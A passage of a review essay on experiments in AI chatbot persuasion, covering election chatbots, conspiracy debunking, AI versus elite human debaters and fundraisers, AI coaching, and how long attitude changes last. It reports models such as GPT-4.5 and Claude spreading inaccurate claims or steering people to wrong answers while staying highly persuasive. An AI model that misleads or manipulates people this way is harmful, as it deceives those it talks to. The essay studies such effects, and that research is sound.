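Lin and colleagues also tested versions of their chatbots that avoided facts. In Canada, avoiding facts cut the gain in votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but it made no detectable difference for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. An AI fact-checker found that chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Waldron, politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same verdict.

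The American results are much smaller than those from Canada and Poland. Americans had probably already heard most of what there was to know about Trump, which would fit Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaigns fail late in a general election. The Harris chatbot still moved opponents about four times as far as traditional advertisements had in tests during the previous two elections. The sceptics were right that voters in such an election are hard to move, but they were wrong to think a better persuader would gain nothing.

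### Conspiracy theories

Much of the interest in persuasive chatbots began with a study of beliefs that psychologists had thought especially resistant to argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The researchers gave GPT-4 these answers and each person's rating of their own belief, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. GPT-4 could therefore begin with the evidence that each person found convincing.

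About 2,190 Americans took part, and their belief in conspiracy theories fell by 20% on average, according to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true. This is consistent with the trade-off that Hackenburg found, because there is plenty of accurate evidence against most popular conspiracy theories, so a model arguing against them has less need to invent any.

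The two original experiments found very large effects of 0.79 and 1.15 SD. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg launched the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomised trials on whether generative AI makes people's beliefs more or less accurate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that the review's average effect on conspiracy beliefs was a reduction of 0.45 SD across nine trials. That is about half the size of the original effects, but almost three times the effect of the first deep canvassing trial on the people who answered the door.

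Effects on believers can look bigger than they are when reported in standard deviations. Only people who rate their theory at 50 or higher can take part in these studies, so their first ratings lie close together and the standard deviation is small. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, a shift of 13 points came to 0.88 SD. With a standard deviation of 25 points, roughly that of the ratings after the conversations in the first experiment, the same shift would be about 0.5 SD.

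In the same experiment, 23% of believers (those who started above the midpoint of the scale) moved to disbelief (below the midpoint) after the debunking conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. So most believers became less sure, and only a minority gave the theory up. Even among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, belief fell by 9.8 points more than in the control group. For everyone else the figure was 14.7 points, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

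The chatbot had a substantial effect even on people who reported that nearly everyone close to them shared the belief, which is some evidence against the view that people hold such beliefs mainly to signal loyalty to a group. But a lower number on a slider is weak evidence of a deep change, which should also alter what people think about related matters. Argyle and colleagues looked for something like that in their political experiments. People whose views had moved closer to their opponents' were in most cases no more willing to respect those opponents or see them as reasonable.

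### Do the experiments exaggerate?

All these results come from paid participants. Hackenburg's participants could have collected their full fee after two turns, and they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so many of them must have found the conversation interesting. But they were there to take a survey and had not chosen the subject. Velez and colleagues object that few people have such conversations in ordinary life.

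The participants are also unusually attentive. Of the 3,988 people who entered the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the researchers excluded about 300 who failed an attention check and 1,828 who did not describe a conspiracy theory. The results therefore apply to careful readers who will admit to believing one.

Participants may also guess what the researchers want and report it to be polite. If so, announcing the chatbot's purpose should have increased the effect. Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief fell by 9.1 points, slightly less than the 10.9 in the normal version. The group whose chatbot avoided facts provides a better test. That chatbot also told people that their theory was false, so anyone who wanted to please the researchers had the same cue, and belief fell by 3.8 points. If politeness explained that whole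 drop, it would account for about a third of the normal effect.

People also don't seem to defer to a chatbot just because it is a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that debunking works even when participants think they are talking to a human. In *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but the chatbot still reduced belief by 10.7 points among those with low trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. People who were only being polite would have no reason to agree less with a source they thought biased. None of this is a direct test, however. Broockman and Kalla had a better safeguard in Miami, where the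 surveys appeared unrelated to the canvassing.

Researchers could also get large effects by choosing questions on which people have hardly any opinion. Hackenburg's 707 issues included many that few voters think about, and for the first ten the researchers avoided positions that nearly everyone supported or opposed. But many voters do think about the minimum wage and presidential elections. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, changed attitudes on an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax with written messages alone. Familiarity probably reduces the effect, as the American election results suggest. In the study by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, and if anything it moved people less when they started with stronger views.

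The conspiracy experiments raise a different doubt, because a chatbot that corrects a falsehood has the evidence on its side. If facts are what persuade people, a chatbot might be less persuasive when spreading a falsehood, since it would have to invent evidence and listeners might see through it. The political experiments offer only indirect evidence on this, because a view about the minimum wage isn't false in the way that a story about a faked moon landing is. But they do show that people's own checking gives them little protection. In one of Hackenburg's studies, 44% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate when it was instructed to use facts, and it was still among the most persuasive models the team tested.

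## Chatbots against expert persuaders, and as their coaches

Most chatbot experiments include no human persuader. To find out whether AI adds anything to what humans can already do, researchers have to compare it with skilled people who also type their messages, have the same few minutes and have a good reason to try. The first such comparisons used ordinary people. A later one used champion debaters and professional fundraisers, then let some of the debaters train with the AI that had beaten them.

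### Early contests with ordinary people

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had Israelis discuss five policy questions, such as a tax on fatty food, with either another person or a bot running on GPT-4. People changed 19.2% of their answers after live chats with the bot and 23.6% after live chats with a person, a difference that chance could easily explain. With only 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either side. The human partners also had little reason to try to persuade, because their only instructions were to cover all five questions.

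*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 participants took part in short, formal debates. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than against a human who lacked them. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 64%. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22% higher than against a human who also lacked them, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Having the details did not detectably help human opponents.

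The study doesn't establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. It originally found a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without that information, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported an error in the comparison, and the corrected difference is not significant (p = 0.07). The corrected result is closer to that of the much larger British study, in which personal information added less than a point.

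Human persuaders in such studies rarely had money at stake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders when they succeeded. Either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk quiz takers into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, while the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with humans 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, compared with 62.4% when a human was misleading them and 55.1% when Claude was.

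Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It led human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question and lost about a point with each later one, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. Most of this decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise, a drop that did not occur with human persuaders.

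This looks like Mercier's vigilance, since people seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable and discounted what it said next. But they could notice only because they already knew some of the answers. A voter who hears an invented cost for a new tram line usually has nothing to compare it with. A chatbot that mostly told the truth might not lose trust in this way.

Not every model shared Claude's lead over human persuaders. In a second experiment, quiz takers followed DeepSeek v3 about as often as they had followed the humans in the first, although DeepSeek was still better than the humans at misleading them.

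### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues set up a much harder contest in four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes. The software randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information.

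The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers tried to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, choosing those they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held at least 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group, except the random crowd workers, won £1,000.

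| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Immediate effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | £12 an hour, and £10 for the best tenth | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, and about £8 per conversation | Four days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, and about £8.50 per conversation | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
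| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, and about £10 per conversation | About 8 more hours, with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | None | None | About 13 |

AI therefore led the random workers by 8.2 points and the debaters, before coaching, by 4.6. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. AI was ahead on all ten proposals. (Most of these gains had worn off when the researchers contacted people again months later.)

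No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill well, and the statistical method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average. But when Hackenburg and colleagues removed that adjustment, only 3 of their 318 individual estimates were clearly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

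The humans also differed surprisingly little from one another. The winners of a tournament with more than a thousand entrants did only 2.5 points better than random workers, and people with an average of nine years' experience in competitive debating did 3.6 points better. Canvassers with ten thousand conversations' worth of experience beat the random workers by about as much as the tournament winners did. In text chats with strangers, there don't seem to be any exceptionally persuasive people for a chatbot to imitate.

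The text-chat format suited the AI, however. Canvassers couldn't watch the other person's face, and most of their experience was presumably in person. The software also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. All the conversations were between strangers, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with the listener's trust.

It is less clear how much humans would gain from being seen and heard. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than written ones, and in which good, non-judgemental listening during video calls didn't increase persuasion. In their own study, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. That casts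 some doubt on whether written deep canvassing would beat the AI, though few of these persuaders had trained in it.

### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. After a chat of about ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

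Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Most of Claude's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but Claude's donors gave about 13 pence more on average.

This was a fair contest in one respect, since the canvassers were raising money for a cause they knew well. But the donors' decision was easy, because they had only just earned the pound and giving it away cost them almost nothing. A canvasser skilled at overcoming people's reluctance to sign up for monthly payments may have had little chance to use that skill.

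### How much of the lead comes from speed

On average, a debater took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words and began its reply in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a debater. Models follow length limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to keep the running average on target. For example, if the target was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, they would ask it for 42 from then on.

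The AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than the coached debaters at full speed, but at human speed its lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI had slightly more chance to make its case than the debaters did, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs averaged 4.7. Multiplying turns by the length of a typical reply gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI and 280 for a coached debater, compared with about 1,900 for the AI at full speed.

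So the AI seems to have won by writing far more in the time available, and there is no sign that it chose its words better than a good debater. That shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about chatbots, since a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down. But if the amount said is what matters, AI's lead over debaters should shrink considerably in spoken conversation. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at about 150. In 95 seconds a debater could say about 240 words, nearly as many as the AI wrote per reply, and an AI that spoke much faster would be hard to follow. Researchers could test this prediction by repeating the contest over the phone.

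The results of Salvi and colleagues also fit this explanation. They told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage of the debate, and the human debaters wrote more. When GPT-4 had no personal details about its opponent, it was not clearly more persuasive than the humans.

#### What claim density explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words helped because they contained more facts. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of these claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was just as strong among the human groups alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

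People's ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI took about 12 points each off their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points off their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood.

This still doesn't prove that facts caused the persuasion. The 89% is based on the averages of 13 groups, which also differed in who the persuaders were, how hard they had prepared and how quickly they wrote. The speed limit was a randomised test, but it reduced the words, the facts and the pace all at once. We can be fairly confident that writing more, faster, makes an AI more persuasive in text, but less confident that the facts are the reason.

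The debaters' figures don't quite fit the theory. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Yet when the AI went from 12 claims to 37, it gained about 4 points. If every tripling added that much, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by 3 or 4 points. The debaters must have made up the difference in another way, perhaps by choosing claims that suited the person they were talking to. A chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories also did at least as well when it gave short answers with fewer claims.

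More claims might be more persuasive for several reasons, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by keeping the length and speed of replies constant and randomly varying how many facts they contain. Adding weak facts should help if people are impressed by the number, but not if it takes one good argument to persuade them.

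If persuasion depends on the number of claims, accuracy may give a persuader little advantage. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought the partner had lied (0.05). Unlike the quiz takers, people discussing an unfamiliar policy often have little to check a claim against.

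Liu and colleagues had proposed confident wording as a different explanation for AI's advantage. In the quiz, Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than humans did, and this seemed to account for part of its lead. But in the contest with experts, the AIs used fewer such words than their human opponents and still won. Confident wording may help in some settings, but it can't be the general reason for AI's advantage.

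Claim density may also matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, telling people more about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. The researchers therefore had Claude give donors concrete facts about what their money would achieve, an approach that had worked better for actions. The content of the facts may matter more there than their number.

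### Practising with an AI coach

Kokotajlo's real-world example of a coach was a New York Times tool for persuading people to get vaccinated, which he considered a worrying precedent. The tool shows that respectable organisations will offer such help, but he gave no evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

The best evidence on whether people can learn from a persuasive AI comes from the coached debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the original debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. Then they argued the same topics again for the same prizes.

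The debaters learned to imitate the AI to some extent, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Even a debater who has learned that the AI wins with 37 facts can't type that many, and the small gain is about what one would expect from so few extra claims.

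The upper end of that interval, a gain of 2.5 points, would be a 30% improvement on the debaters' original 8.3. Kokotajlo said an improvement of that proportion would make a coach a big deal, so the result leaves some room for his hopes. But there was no comparison group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even some of the 1.0-point gain could have come from extra practice or from weaker debaters not coming back.

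The experiment tested practice before the conversations, so it provides little evidence about live advice. During a conversation, the debaters had to remember what they had learned, think of facts and type them out without help. A live coach could have supplied facts that they had no time to find. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which ruled out much of what a live coach would do.

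Elite debaters may also be the wrong people for an AI to coach. In *Coaching Sales Agents?* (2020), Luo, Qin and colleagues randomly assigned 429 sales agents at a financial company to an AI coach or a human one. The AI coach analysed recordings of the agents' calls and gave feedback. Middle-ranking agents benefited most from having the AI instead of a human. The best agents disliked taking advice from a machine, and the worst got more feedback than they could absorb.

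A new group of weak agents improved substantially when the researchers gave them less feedback. In a third trial, both weak and strong agents did best when a human manager passed on the AI's advice. A coach could therefore help an ordinary volunteer canvasser more than it helped world champions, provided it didn't overwhelm the canvasser with feedback.

### Live advice during a conversation

No published trial appears to have given a human persuader live AI coaching designed to change someone's political or moral views and then measured whether those views changed. The closest experiments either used assistants with other aims or measured sales and customer service.

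Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, came closest in form. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 people who disagreed about American gun laws and had them argue online. In some pairs, GPT-3 regularly offered one person three rewordings of a message before it was sent. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged it as legitimate and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. People accepted a rewording two-thirds of the time.

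People whose partners used the assistant rated the conversation about 4 points higher and became somewhat more willing to respect their opponents' right to argue their case. But the assistant didn't move either person's views on gun laws any further than an ordinary conversation did. Its benefits were no longer detectable nearly three months later.

Argyle and colleagues had expected no effect on views because they designed the assistant to leave the content of the arguments alone, so the result doesn't show that live coaches fail to persuade. It does suggest that making someone feel heard is not enough to change their mind, at least in a short written exchange with a stranger. To persuade, a coach would probably also have to supply better arguments or stories.

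#### Customer service and sales

Companies have tested live suggestions on a larger scale. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba who dealt with returns, refunds and late deliveries by text chat. The company gave a random group an assistant that worked out the customer's problem and drafted a solution, which staff could send, change or ignore. Staff with the assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings, but their customers were just as likely as other customers to come back with the same problem within three days.

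The assistant helped the weakest staff most. The best fifth got lower ratings and more repeat complaints with it, apparently because using it drew their attention away from the customer and slowed their replies. Ni and colleagues compare this with earlier research by Brynjolfsson and others in technical support, where an assistant also helped less skilled workers most. The trial involved solving delivery problems rather than persuasion, but any live coach could cause similar distraction. A canvasser who keeps looking down at a phone may lose track of the conversation, and this would probably hurt a good canvasser's results more than a weak one's.

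The largest reported gain comes from selling, which is closer to persuasion. *SalesRLAgent* (2025) describes a 90-day trial in which 217 sales representatives either worked as usual or also received live guidance on how a conversation was going and how to answer objections. The group with guidance converted 43% more of its prospects into customers, which would exceed Kokotajlo's 30%. But the paper describes the trial only briefly, and staff said the tool also helped them spot promising customers early, so some of the gain could have come from spending more time on people who were already likely to buy.

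Choosing the right people to approach can be valuable even if the persuader says nothing new. In a large randomised trial at a Chinese insurance agency, Xing Liu (2024) found that agents sold 14% more when an AI told them which customers seemed most interested. A political coach could do the same by telling canvassers which doors to knock on. This would win a campaign more votes for its money without making any single conversation more persuasive, so trials of coaches need to measure the effects of better targeting and better persuasion separately.

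AI help with writing has also done well outside live conversation. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarises research by Shin and Kim on more than 820,000 complaints by American consumers about financial companies. Complaints that had probably been written with AI were more likely to win compensation or some other remedy. This may be partly because people who use AI to complain have better cases or are more persistent, but Shin and Kim also ran two experiments to test for a causal effect.

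#### Coaching a person or replacing them

People seem to do better in negotiations when an AI negotiates for them than when it advises them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared groups that bargained unaided with groups whose members had an AI adviser, an AI coach or an AI delegate that negotiated for them. The adviser raised the groups' results by about 1% and the coach by about 5%, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The delegate raised them by about 16%, though this gain was also uncertain after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People may still prefer to stay in charge. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment in which more than 200 participants preferred an adviser to a delegate, although they did better with the delegate.

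In written persuasion, a human may add little to an AI coach. A canvasser who pastes in whatever the coach suggests is only relaying a chatbot's messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people chose from several AI drafts the one they thought most persuasive, and their choices did no better than unselected drafts. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that an AI sales agent working alone on shopping websites turned 11.26% of the visitors it talked to into buyers, compared with 11.20% for human staff. The AI cost 1.8% as much per conversation. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the agent, so the result needs independent confirmation, but savings on that scale would tempt most employers to do without human staff.

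Offer-Westort and colleagues also built an automated agent to replace the canvasser instead of advising one. It was designed to hold deep canvassing conversations on social media about prejudice against transgender people.

A coach therefore matters most where people would listen less readily to a machine than to a person, such as on a doorstep, in a boardroom or between old friends. Friends may be the most important case, because Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage over human strangers may not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. A coach would let such a persuader combine that trust with the AI's arguments.

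A campaign could test this fairly cheaply by asking volunteers to talk to a friend about a local vote and giving a random half of them live suggestions through an earpiece or phone. It could then measure the friends' views a week later and again after three months, using a survey that appeared unrelated. Comparing the friends' answers with those of strangers the same volunteers had canvassed would show whether trust makes the coach's advice more effective.

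## How long the changes last and whether people act on them

A voter persuaded by a campaign's chatbot in January has to stay persuaded for ten months for it to affect a November vote. Most chatbot experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, but some researchers have contacted their participants again between a week and ten months later. On political questions, they usually found that more than half of the effect had disappeared within about a month.

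Four other trials add to the follow-ups from the large political experiments. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk to Americans about transgender rights. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, tested GPT-3.5's arguments about free trade and legal kidney markets. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift the moral judgements of about 50 people. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) used a guided conversation to make people more willing to admit they might be wrong.

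| Study | Issue | Immediate effect | Delay | Remaining effect | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1 week | 1.7 points (not distinguishable from zero) | 43% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgements (index of change) | 0.11 | 2 weeks | 0.13 | About 120% |
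| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility (7-point scale) | 0.19 points | 2 weeks | 0.19 points | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies (0 to 100) | About 10 points | 1 month | About 4 points | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tuition for undocumented immigrants (share in favour) | 13 pp | About 1 month | 5 pp | About 40% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump (0 to 100) | About 3 points | Over 1 month | 0.8 to 1 point | 26% to 34% |
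| *Deep canvassing using AI* | Prejudice against immigrants | 0.13 SD | 5 weeks | About 0.05 SD | 30% to 40% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | Belief down about 20% | 2 months | Belief still down about 20% | About 100% |
| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | Kidney markets and free trade | Detectable | 18 weeks | Detectable | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | British policies (0 to 100) | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points | 14% |
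| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, humans | British policies (0 to 100) | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) | 5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | Donations out of £1 | 21 pence | About 4.5 months | Not detectable | – |

### Ten months after talking to an AI or an expert

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had discussed British policies, and 2,782 of them (about 69%) rated the same proposals again. Most had had their conversations about ten months earlier. AI still had a measurable effect and was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, but both effects had shrunk a great deal.

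The results don't show that AI's changes last better, even though 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The 95% confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share that remained could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. If the human persuaders had also kept 14%, they would have had 1.0 point left, which is well within the interval for their remaining effect (−1.1 to 1.9). AI may have had more effect left only because its initial effect was larger.

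Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that AI's effect faded faster, though there was some reason to expect it. People tend to hold less firmly to views they adopted without much thought, and AI's long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections. The researchers had not preregistered a plan for the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate results.

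Most of the loss seems to happen early. In the earlier British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect was left after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% every month, about 0.01% would have been left after ten months. The later study found 14%, which suggests that fading slows down, although the two studies used different models and mostly different issues.

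### The month after the Harris and Trump chatbots

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversation. They compared how far each person's candidate rating had moved during the chat with how far it still was from its starting point at the follow-up. Across all participants, about 34% of the initial shift remained.

This method probably overstates how much of the change lasted. A slider rating measures someone's view imprecisely, so a second rating a few minutes later would help predict a third one a month later even if the chatbot had changed nothing. Lin and colleagues ran simulations to defend the method, but they treated the first rating as exact, so the simulations don't rule this out. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly avoids the problem and gives a retention share of 26%, but by that comparison the remaining effect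 is too small to distinguish from zero.

The results for voting intentions are just as uncertain. The chatbots' effect on the share of people who would vote for Harris hardly fell, from 3.1 percentage points to 3.0, while their effect on the share who would vote for Trump fell from 2.2 to 0.0. Each follow-up figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between the candidates may well be due to chance. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, cites the persistence of about a third of the effect in response to critics who thought the first shifts were too volatile to matter. It is reasonable to conclude from the study that some effect lasts, but the data provide little information about its size.

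### People who drop out

Some people drop out before every follow-up, and this attrition can produce an apparent effect where there was none. Suppose a chatbot argues for a tram line to 1,000 residents, half of whom support it and half of whom oppose it, and changes nobody's mind. If it annoys 100 of the opponents so much that they ignore the later survey, supporters will make up 500 of the remaining 900, or 56%. The control group will still be at 50%, so the chatbot will appear to have raised support by nearly 6 percentage points.

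About 16% of Lin's participants didn't return, with similar numbers dropping out of each chatbot group. To check how much this might matter, Lin and colleagues assumed that all the missing people had gone back to their original views. The estimated share of the change that lasted then fell from about a third to about a quarter. The assumption is cautious, since some of the missing people had presumably kept part of the change.

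When one group has lost more people than the other, a stricter check estimates how far off the result could be in the worst case. The researchers remove people from the group that lost fewer until both have lost the same share. They do this calculation twice, removing the people with the highest ratings the first time and those with the lowest the second. The true effect should lie between the two results.

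Crabtree and colleagues needed this worst-case check for dropouts because their control group had no conversation. Only 1.5% of that group dropped out before the first ratings, compared with 12.2% of the people assigned to talk to the chatbot. Warmth towards transgender people rose by about 4 points straight after the conversation, but in the worst case it would have fallen by 2. Stated willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition, was the only measure that still showed a gain in the worst case. More than half of the remaining participants did not return a week later, and the worst case was then negative for every measure.

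The comparison with experts is more reliable. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked to a human, and AI's advantage remained after similar checks.

### Politeness towards researchers

Politeness might explain part of an immediate effect, but it much less easily explains one that remains ten months later. To answer out of politeness then, participants would have to remember which side their chat partner had taken and still want to please the researchers. Many people in the contest with experts had discussed several policies, which would have made the sides harder to remember. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore argue that politeness or careless answering is unlikely to explain the lasting effect.

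Their argument applies only to the part of the change that lasted, so it suggests that about 2 of the original 13 points were sincere. The other 11 may have been sincere changes that faded, or some of them may never have been sincere, and the follow-up can't show which.

Mahjabin and Baten found that 14.5% of people scored reliably higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility after the conversation they tested, against 4.5% of a control group, and that the average gain was the same two weeks later. But the conversation had taught people what intellectual humility is and why it is useful, and the questionnaire then asked them how humble they were. Someone who had learned which answers sounded good could easily repeat them two weeks later, so the lasting gain is weaker evidence of a lasting change in people than it seems.

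### Deep canvassing by AI

Deep canvassing is the natural test for a chatbot meant to change people's views lastingly, because human canvassers have used it to do so. In a trial of deep canvassing about immigrants, about 70% of the effect on policy views remained after three to six months.

In *Deep canvassing using AI*, 1,111 Americans talked to an AI that either discussed immigration in the manner of a deep canvasser or discussed a neutral subject. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.13 SD and raised support for policies favourable to immigrants by 0.15 SD. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, 30% to 40% of these effects remained.

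The comparison with the human record, which makes the AI look much worse, is unfair to the AI because its effect was first measured straight after the conversation. The canvassers' effect was first measured a week later, when the quickest fading may already have happened. The gap is smaller in absolute terms. The AI had an effect of roughly 0.05 SD on policy views after five weeks, against 0.08 SD for the canvassers after several months. The canvassers also had to persuade whoever opened the door, whereas the AI talked to paid participants.

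*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, a later version of the same study by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, reports an immediate reduction in prejudice of 0.12 SD and a reduction after five weeks of 2.56 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If people's answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, 2.56 points would be 0.10 SD, which is most of the original effect. Even if the standard deviation were 50 points, about the largest possible on such a scale, more than 40% of the effect would remain. The earlier retention figure of 30% to 40% may therefore be too low for prejudice.

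In the transcripts, the strongest predictor of change was an exchange in which the AI asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information didn't predict change, whereas in the policy debates the most persuasive chatbots supplied the most facts. The personal exchange may not have caused the change, though, because people who readily admit that they have no experience of a subject may be easier to persuade about it anyway.

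#### Attempts on transgender prejudice

Two teams tried to reproduce the success of the Miami canvassers with a chatbot. Crabtree and colleagues gave GPT-4o a plan based on deep canvassing and told it to fit its arguments to each person's moral values, such as fairness or respect for authority. GPT-4o put fairness first in about nine conversations out of ten, and it matched both of a person's leading values in only 36% of conversations. People whose values it matched better warmed more at first, but they had no additional advantage a week later.

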